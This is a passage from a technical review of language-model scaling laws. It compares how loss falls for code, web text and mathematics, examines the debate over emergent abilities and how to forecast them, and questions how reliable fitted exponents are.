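This exponent is 0.185 for code and 0.178 for web text. The two values are close because code's larger parameter exponent almost offsets its smaller data exponent. In the loss-to-loss law, k is about 1.04, well within the range that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found. The reducible losses of compute-optimal models trained on code and on web text would therefore fall at almost the same rate, even though the models would have very different shapes.

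The difference matters when a developer can't choose the best ratio, most obviously because there isn't enough code. Luo and colleagues' cleaned collection had 896 billion tokens. Under their law, a compute-optimal run would use all of it once to train a model of only 3.4 billion parameters, which would take about 1.8 × 10^22 operations. Chinchilla used more than 30 times as much compute. If the developer enlarged the model without finding more code, the data term would stay at about 0.02 and progress would slow. A developer with the same number of web-text tokens could train a much larger model before progress slowed.

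Luo and colleagues think most prominent code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer partly because training data is scarce and partly because uses such as code completion need fast responses. Larger models would still help if developers had enough data to train them.

### Why code might need more data

Luo and colleagues attribute the high ratio to repetition. Programs follow a limited set of syntactic rules and reuse the same templates and idioms, so a model learns the common patterns early. After that, most new code contains little the model hasn't already seen, so it needs a great deal of text to encounter unfamiliar uses. A larger model helps because it can better represent how simple constructs combine into complex algorithms. Removing duplicate files doesn't solve the problem, since different files can still use the same patterns.

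This explanation fits the exponents, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by comparing collections of code with different amounts of repetition. They recommend selecting more complex code, which should help more than collecting more of the same if they are right. Besiroglu and colleagues mention some indirect support from DeepSeek, whose researchers found that models needed fewer tokens per parameter when the data was of higher quality. So a difference in quality between two collections of web pages could have some of the same effect as a difference between web pages and code.

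Luo and colleagues call code "data-hungry". *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) defines the term more precisely for skills: a skill is data-hungry at a given compute budget if the best model for it is smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the best model for general performance. The budget matters because a domain can be data-hungry at one scale and not at another. According to the two fitted laws, code needs more tokens per parameter than web text only above about 10^18 operations, slightly less compute than the smallest run in Luo and colleagues' experiment used.

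### Seven programming languages

If code scales differently from web text, individual programming languages may also scale differently from one another. To investigate this, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 420 models for *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, each on a single language, with ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens. The training data paired Python programs with versions in the other languages, which should reduce differences between languages in what the programs do.

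The table gives their fitted constants. The last column is the compute exponent ab/(a+b), calculated from the first two columns as for Luo and colleagues' law.

| Language | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 | 0.19 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 | 0.32 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 | 0.45 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 | 0.33 |
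| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 | 0.26 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 | 0.49 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 | 0.43 |

Taken at face value, these differences are much larger than the one between code and web text. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4 times as much compute for Go and about 40 times as much for Python.

In the constants that Yang and colleagues published, Python has the lowest parameter exponent of the seven languages, and Rust is above it on both exponents. By the compute exponent, Go, JavaScript and Rust gain most from scale and Python gains least. These constants don't support the paper's claims that Python has the highest exponents and that interpreted languages such as Python gain more from scale than compiled ones such as Rust.

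The irreducible losses do match their description. They attribute C#'s loss, the lowest, to its strict type system and standard conventions, and Python's, the highest, to its flexibility and variety of styles. TypeScript, which adds optional types to JavaScript, has a slightly lower loss than JavaScript. Some of this ordering could reflect how the tokenizer splits each language.

The exponents are also hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' law. All seven data exponents are above 1.1, around four times the 0.298 that Luo and colleagues found for a mixture of languages. They are also all larger than the corresponding parameter exponents. With these constants, the best number of tokens per parameter should fall as the compute budget grows, roughly as C^(−0.15) for Go and C^(−0.69) for Python. Under Luo and colleagues' law, it rises as C^0.24.

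Part of the conflict may arise because some fits set the irreducible loss too high and compensated with a larger exponent, a common trade-off when fitting scaling laws. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some languages are more predictable than others, but weak evidence about how fast loss falls with scale in each.

Yang and colleagues also used their results to decide how much training data to give each language. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. The first got 50 billion tokens of every language, and the second got a mix based on their fitted laws and on how much each pair of languages helped each other. On MultiPL-E, a set of programming problems in several languages, the average success rate was 19.8% for the first model and 21.3% for the second. Most of the improvement came from Python, which rose from 23.2% to 29.9%, while JavaScript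 and C# each fell by 1.2 percentage points. But the second model got about 50% more Python data, so it would probably have done better at Python even if the fitted exponents were wrong.

The December 2025 version of the study lists assembly among the languages it doesn't cover. Security analysts read this low-level language to look for flaws in programs whose source code they don't have.

### Thinner evidence for mathematics

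Research on how mathematics scales began earlier than research on code but has produced fewer results. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained similar transformers on images, video and mathematics problems, and compared them with earlier results for language. For mathematics, they found that reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.17. They reported an exponent of −0.048 for language, but they couldn't estimate language's irreducible loss and fitted the curve without it. Leaving it out makes an exponent look closer to zero, so mathematics doesn't necessarily improve three or four times as fast as language.

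Their images offer a cleaner comparison, because the models were nearly identical and each fit included an irreducible loss. The same photographs gave compute exponents of 0.19 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.16 at 16 by 16, and 0.10 at 32 by 32. This shows fairly clearly that the data can change an exponent even when the method stays the same, though differences in image resolution may be a poor guide to differences between kinds of text.

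Henighan and colleagues also found that the best model size grew at a similar rate in every domain, as compute to a power between 0.64 and 0.75. This exponent describes only how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated a lower value for text, about 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* describes two explanations for the gap between the Hoffmann estimate and an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues. One group attributed the gap to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up period and the tuning of the optimizer. Another attributed it mostly to leaving some parameters out of the count.

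The mathematics in these experiments was also very different from that in textbooks or research papers. A program generated all the problems, and easy ones appeared many times in training while some hard ones never appeared. The fitted exponents changed with the difficulty of the test problems, so even this narrow domain had no single scaling rate. The team estimated an irreducible loss of 0.28 when they extrapolated model size but 0.14 when they extrapolated compute, and they suspected that one of their training settings had distorted the compute curve.

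The closest equivalent to Luo and colleagues' experiment for real mathematical text is Brandfonbrener and colleagues' set of 88 models trained on ProofPile 2. Reducible loss fell only slightly faster with ProofPile 2 than with educational web pages (k = 1.07). But ProofPile 2 also contains scientific papers and code, and nobody has measured its best ratio of tokens to parameters the way Luo and colleagues did for code.

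More recent studies of mathematics measure other things. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. Saved copies with lower loss scored better on mathematics problems after further training. This is evidence that loss matters, but the study can't give a parameter exponent because it used only one model size. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits success rates on MATH, a set of competition problems, to the compute used for Pythia models, which were all trained on the same general collection of text. The exponent can change with the number of attempts allowed per problem. It describes how an ability grows with compute on that fixed mixture, not how quickly models learn to predict mathematical text.

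Mathematical text may also affect how fast models improve at code. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models trained on different mixtures by their loss on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A single data exponent of 0.28 for all the models explained only 17% of the variation. Models whose training data lacked either code or mathematics improved more slowly with additional data than models trained on the full mixture, so the poor fit was not due only to differences in starting loss.

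## The view that loss alone does not forecast abilities

A developer who can predict how fast loss will fall on code or web text may still not be able to predict what the next model can do. Some researchers argue that this is true even when every model trains on the same data, because an ability can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly. If they are right, understanding better how domains differ would improve forecasts of loss but do little to improve forecasts of abilities.

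### Abilities that appear suddenly

Much of the debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear only in large models. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations.

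Another of their examples, the Word in Context benchmark, shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. The benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same basic design, but it needed 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations.

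Wei and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. This loss fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. So the models were improving in a way that their scores didn't reflect, but the team couldn't use the loss to predict when the scores would start to rise.

Scale alone did not determine which tasks a model could do. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many parameters scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues mention PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Nobody has trained the models needed to separate the effects of the two.

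### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has an answer of n tokens and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

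accuracy = p^n = e^(−n × loss)

The second form follows because the loss on a token is −ln p. The table shows what happens to a ten-token answer as p rises.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
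| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of exactly correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only that share might think the model had suddenly learned the task, although the number of wrong tokens had been falling steadily.

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.4 gets a ten-token answer right about once in 10,000 attempts, so on a test with 1,000 questions it will probably score zero.

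To test the argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. As model size increased, scores for exact answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is the right option. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under the second rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

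This is strong evidence that scoring explains some reported jumps. It also offers a way to forecast them, by extrapolating the loss on a task's answers to estimate when exact answers will become common. But the loss has to be measured on the task itself, because a loss curve for web text or a company's own code doesn't give the value of p for arithmetic.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A program that exploits a software flaw usually fails if one essential step is wrong, so an attacker gains little from a model that gets most of the steps right. For such an ability, the jump from 11% to 60% is a real change in what people can do with the model, even if nothing inside it changed suddenly.

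Some jumps, including those at Du and colleagues' loss thresholds, remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into English from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where performance still rises abruptly. The survey also argues that the formula Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used in their 2023 paper to look for emergence on BIG-Bench can miss jumps. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some reported abilities are mirages, and they don't rule out real ones.

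### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The argument about long answers doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick an option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates where predictability breaks down on these tests. It uses five public model families and twelve benchmarks, and calculates for each question how closely a model's result tracks its training compute.

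Getting from loss to a multiple-choice score takes several steps. The model first gives the correct answer a probability among everything it could write next. The scorer then divides that probability by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options' probabilities add up to one. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, the probability from the first step correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the second step, this was true for only about 40% of them, and the final step lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

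The second step makes accuracy hard to forecast from loss because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.5, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

A model can start getting a question wrong as its loss improves. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.2 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.3, the loss on the correct answer falls from 3.0 to 1.6 nats, but the model switches to the wrong option. This is plausible because Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability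 on the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude.

The Brier score is also hard to predict, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This is consistent with the 2023 paper, where the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, because a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict. The 2024 paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, though the large spread in these probabilities could make this difficult.

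The paper's measurements are for single questions, and the score on a whole benchmark is usually steadier. The paper argues that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. But it doesn't measure how much error this adds to a forecast for a whole benchmark.

### How often scores follow loss

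In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used published results for models trained on several web collections to test whether scores on 46 tasks followed a simple curve that becomes a straight line once the loss is transformed. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed such a curve. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

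The text used to measure loss also mattered. The team compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code, and measured their loss on both C4 and text in 100 programming languages.

| Task | At equal loss on C4 | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups score about the same | Models trained on C4 score higher |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation) | Models trained on RedPajama score higher | Models trained on C4 score higher |

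A likely reason is that models trained on C4 are trained on little code and predict it badly. A C4 model that has the same loss on code as a RedPajama model is probably stronger in other respects, so it does better on tests of ordinary English. In this comparison, a forecaster who changed only the validation text would reach the opposite conclusion about which training data was better for CoQA.

The experimental setup could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores went both up and down as loss fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the models' losses being too close together.

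The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as the share of abilities that anyone could ever forecast. As the paper notes, some of the 28 irregular tasks might look more regular with a wider range of models or better tests. The 39% comes from 46 tasks in one set of experiments, although the tasks and training collections were standard.

Better results are possible when researchers hold more things constant. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their main data mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. With 20 tokens per parameter, scores on twelve benchmarks followed

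−ln(score) = A/C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero.

The formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on the GSM8K mathematics problems, was 5.6. Predicting scores directly from compute also worked better than predicting loss first and converting it to scores, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps.

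This is good evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable on a fixed mixture of training data. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, since weaker ones were too noisy. Their method can forecast how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

### The role of chance

Most charts of emergence show one training run for each model size, so luck is easy to mistake for an effect of scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do this and a group that mostly couldn't.

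The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Because each run either succeeds or fails, a chart with one run per size could show a sudden jump at almost any point in this range. The runs still split into two groups when they were scored with a continuous measure based on loss instead of exact answers, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the split.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of its final layers at random 80 times and continued training on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU. The training mixture had a large effect on the odds of success:

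- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format.
- With 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, and the rest scored at least as well as guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better.

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters needed a smaller share of MMLU questions to succeed every time. Across the 80 runs, the smaller model's training loss varied smoothly around a single value, with no sign of the split. However, these runs mainly learned, or failed to learn, an answer format, which is much simpler than the abilities that worry safety researchers.

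In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training and what changes inside the model. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps for most of training. In one task, the model is given a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply the missing item.

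At the smaller sizes, whether a model learned the task at all depended on the seed. With some seeds, the model learned it at widely varying points during training, and with others it still hadn't learned it after 143,000 steps. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the model learned the task with all ten seeds. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied by seed. In a given run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

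The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. In transformers, components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. To repeat a sequence, some heads have to find the matching place in the first copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the version of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning these patterns was the bottleneck.

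The researchers studied the bottleneck further with artificial tasks with known patterns. In one, each output depends on a few positions in a string of zeros and ones. Small transformers could learn any version of this task when the strings had 8 digits, but with 32 digits they learned almost none of the versions within 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads toward the correct positions, the models learned the tested tasks almost immediately.

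These results help explain how loss can fall smoothly while a model gains individual skills suddenly. If the model learns many small skills at different times, each one has little effect on the average loss over all text. The loss curve then shows the model's combined progress but not which skills it has learned.

The evidence is limited because the tasks are elementary and the models have fewer than a billion parameters. The team also used a single test example to measure when each ability appeared, and found that examples of the same task can become solvable at different times. A score averaged over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than the scores in the single-example charts.

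### Synthetic text before ordinary training

Baherwani and colleagues also tested on a small scale whether artificial data can make abilities appear earlier. They trained models with 160 million parameters on synthetic sequences and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. One synthetic dataset had 33 million tokens of nested brackets, and the other had 164 million tokens from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They compared these models with models trained only on the web text, using four seeds for each method.

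Both kinds of synthetic data lowered the final loss. They also helped models learn sooner to complete a word that had already appeared in the passage, even after counting the extra training tokens. But neither kind consistently helped models continue a numbered list, and no model learned to repeat a whole sequence. In one seed, the model trained with cellular automata data learned to work out which of two people in a sentence had received something, while models trained with the other two methods did not.

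The authors caution against drawing firm conclusions because they used four seeds and results varied so much between runs. Still, when loss was lower, one ability appeared earlier and another showed no consistent gain, so no one could have predicted from the improvement in loss alone which ability would benefit.

### Looking for earlier signs

An ability that emerges at a random time can still be forecast if something else reliably appears before it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds, and tracked induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of a token and predict that the same thing will follow again. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. The order in which the runs formed this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (a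 rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be the same order). The head typically formed 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training.

The signal has to be specific to the ability. When Howe used a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, the head that does this formed in all ten runs where he had blocked induction, giving a false alarm each time. A rule that combined the head with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Nobody has such detailed knowledge of the mechanisms behind an ability like finding software flaws.

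Another option is a smoother measure that is closer to the task than general loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models step-by-step solutions written by stronger models and measured how well the models being tested predicted each token. One such measure was how often a model's top prediction matched the next token, with extra weight on rare tokens. A model may predict the tokens of a good solution accurately before it can write one, so these measures could provide a signal while its test score is still near zero.

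Patel and colleagues used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests. The best combination of measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the real scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on FineWeb. The comparison puts loss at somewhat of a disadvantage, because these models had received different kinds of training after pretraining, which can change how well they predict web pages. In a separate test on models still in training, the new measures predicted later scores over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods.

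The most direct attempt to foresee an ability in models that still lack it is Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples move the starting point further. If T is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise and m is the number of fine-tuning examples, their fitted rule is

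T = k · (ln m)^r + c

where k, r and c are constants. A developer can fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, fit the curve, and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is an estimate of the loss at which an ordinary model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted this rule to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss on all four tasks. They then removed the stronger copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked.

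| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the most compute used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, the method succeeded with this much warning but narrowly failed in one case where it had more data, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even the best result falls far short of forecasts made after an ability has appeared. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

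Snell and colleagues' results partly support the use of loss. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss behaved alike, both before and after fine-tuning, if they had trained on the same data. This no longer held when the data changed. Two series of OpenLLaMA models differed only in their training data, and the second began to succeed on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss on C4 than the first. Their method used the 3-billion-parameter models to correctly predict the order in which the two series would begin to succeed on MMLU, which a single loss threshold for both series could not have done.

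The researchers also tested the rule on a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none. The rule predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta never trained a model of that size on the same data. If lowering the loss by 0.15 nats takes 4.6 times as many parameters, even an error of 0.1 nats could change the required size by roughly a factor of three.

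The method also needs a known task and examples of people or models doing it well. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would have to decide in advance which ability to look for and then train a model to have it. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills.

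## Whether the measured differences in exponent are real

Three studies conflict on how to balance model size and data when training a code model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as compute grows, the best model size should grow slightly faster for code than for web text. Luo and colleagues found that code needs far more data. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, trained models on artificial languages and found that text that is easy to compress favors larger models over more data. Code compresses well, so by this result it should need less data than web text.

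### Three designs

Hoffmann and colleagues used the IsoFLOP method to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, C. For each of four budgets, they trained models of several sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed and fitted a parabola to the losses. The lowest point of the parabola gives the best size for that budget. The best size grew as C^0.53 on GitHub code and C^0.50 on C4. They gave no margin of error for either exponent.

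Pandey generated text from random grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences in which each rule has a probability. Grammars with more words and longer rules produced text that was harder to compress. The compression program gzip shrank the simplest dataset to 11% of its original size and the most complex to 61%. Pandey then trained models of six sizes on each dataset and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the results. From the simplest dataset to the most complex, the parameter exponent fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and the data exponent from 1.31 to 0.14.

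Two checks suggest that compressibility matters more than other features of the grammars. The trend remained when all the grammars had the same vocabulary size, and it mostly disappeared when the grammars differed but produced about equally compressible text. Pandey estimated that a developer could match StarCoder, a code model, with 24% less compute by adjusting for compressibility. But this estimate applies a trend from artificial grammars to real code, and Pandey had only preliminary runs on code.

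The last column of the table shows what happens to the best number of tokens per parameter when compute grows a thousandfold.

| Study | Training text | Scale of the runs | Growth of best model size | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | GitHub code | Four compute budgets | C^0.53 | Falls by a third |
| Pandey | Most compressible grammar | 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 0.1 to 100 million tokens | C^0.55 | Falls by half |
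| Luo and colleagues | GitHub code | 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, 2 to 128 billion tokens | C^0.38 | Rises 5 times |

Pandey and Luo et al. draw opposite conclusions from the repetitiveness of code. Luo et al. argue that because code is repetitive, a model learns little from each new token and so needs many tokens. In Pandey's experiments, models learned repetitive text quickly, which left more of the compute budget for parameters.

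### Possible explanations

Scale could explain much of the conflict between these two studies. Pandey's largest run used about 8 × 10^17 operations, a third of the compute in Luo and colleagues' smallest run. Pandey also trained on very little text, with at most 24 tokens per parameter for any model and 0.07 for the largest. If Luo and colleagues' law still holds at 10^17 operations, which is below the range of their data, the best ratio is 15 tokens per parameter for code and 27 for web text. Compared with web text, code would then favor larger models at Pandey's scale but more data at the scale Luo and colleagues studied.

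The conflict between Hoffmann and colleagues and Luo and colleagues is harder to explain, since both trained on real code. They used different tokenizers, but changing the tokenizer mostly affects the coefficient B, not the exponents. It can also change the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but not by enough to explain the conflict. At the budget of Luo and colleagues' largest test, their law gives a ratio for code more than nine times the ratio for web text. Web tokens average 4 or 5 bytes, so code tokens would have to average about half a byte to account for the gap.

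Deduplication is also unlikely to explain the high ratio. Luo and colleagues had removed duplicates, which should reduce the need for data if repetition makes code need more of it. Duplicates could still have affected the older result. If copies of test files remain in the training data, larger models can memorize more of them, which makes extra parameters look more useful than they are.

The test text may matter more, because Luo and colleagues trained on public code from GitHub and tested on a company's private code. Some of what a model learns from additional GitHub files probably doesn't help with private code, which would lower the data exponent and raise the best ratio of data to parameters at large compute budgets. Scoring the same 117 models on unseen GitHub files would show how large this effect is.

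The fitting method may also cause some of the differences. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the IsoFLOP method on simulated runs whose correct answer they knew. The method fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, but the real curve isn't quite a parabola, so the estimated best size can be wrong even without noise. The growth rate still comes out right if the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget, but not if the range of sizes tested is off-center by an amount that changes with the budget. They saw signs of this second problem in the published curves of three prominent studies, including Hoffmann and colleagues'.

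An error of this kind could easily produce the small difference between code and C4. If the four budgets spanned a thousandfold range of compute, a 23% drift in the estimated best model size from the lowest budget to the highest would be enough to turn an exponent of 0.50 into 0.53. Even in perfectly centered simulations, IsoFLOP estimates had about eight times the variance of direct fits. Hoffmann and colleagues' result is therefore very weak evidence that code favors parameters. Moving the exponent from 0.38 to 0.53 would take nearly a threefold drift, which the method alone is unlikely to cause.

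At least one apparent difference between datasets has disappeared with a better fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* points out that for a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for their main mixture gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while their IsoFLOP results for C4 give 73 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula for the main mixture gives 72 billion.

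### Two laws that fit the same runs

Exponents are hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe irreducible loss. The table shows two made-up laws for loss as a function of training data, where x is the number of tokens divided by 2 billion. Law A is 1.80 + 0.50/x^0.37 and law B is 1.74 + 0.555/x^0.30. Their exponents differ by about as much as the data exponents for web text and code do.

| Training tokens | Loss under law A | Loss under law B |
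|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.300 | 2.295 |
| 8 billion | 2.099 | 2.106 |
| 32 billion | 1.979 | 1.982 |
| 128 billion | 1.907 | 1.899 |
| 1.28 trillion | 1.846 | 1.820 |
| 12.8 trillion | 1.820 | 1.780 |

Up to 128 billion tokens, the losses predicted by the two laws never differ by more than 0.008. Czech and colleagues put the typical noise in real experiments at 0.01 to 0.05, so a developer with these runs couldn't tell which law was right. But law B predicts a loss of 1.82 with a tenth of the data that law A needs, and law A never reaches 1.78. Law B is more optimistic at large scale, despite its smaller exponent, because its irreducible loss is lower. An exponent reported without its irreducible loss is therefore a poor guide to future progress.

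The same thing happens with real data. The table compares fits of one formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' own training runs.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Czech and colleagues, 217 runs, less weight on outliers | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
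| Czech and colleagues, errors in the logarithm of loss | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.89 |
| Czech and colleagues, errors in loss | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.91 |

The parameter exponent hardly changes, but the data exponent rises from 0.28 to 0.46 as the estimated irreducible loss rises. Part of this spread comes from the fitting error in the original paper and from the teams using different runs. But Czech and colleagues' three fits use the same runs, and their data exponents still differ by 0.05. The previous comparison relied on a gap of 0.07 between code and web text.

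Leaving out irreducible loss altogether has a larger effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six Pythia models with and without it, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. The fit without it had almost ten times the squared error.

Pandey's published value for irreducible loss on the second most complex grammar is −1,693, which is impossible for a loss. The constants make sense only as logarithms, in which case this fit put irreducible loss at zero. That is implausible, since a random grammar always leaves some uncertainty about the next word. The overall trend in Pandey's exponents may still be right, but the individual values are unreliable.

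### The form of the law

The choice of formula affects code in the same way. Luo and colleagues got an irreducible loss of about 0.22 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and practically zero from the Farseer law. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, developed the Farseer law from about 1,000 models trained on mixtures of web text, mathematics and code. They compared pairs of models of the same size, one trained on 1.41 times as much data as the other. Subtracting one loss from the other removes everything that depends only on model size. The remaining difference followed a power of the amount of data, but the power changed with model size. This led them to a law of the form

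L(N, D) = G(N) + B(N)/D^b(N)

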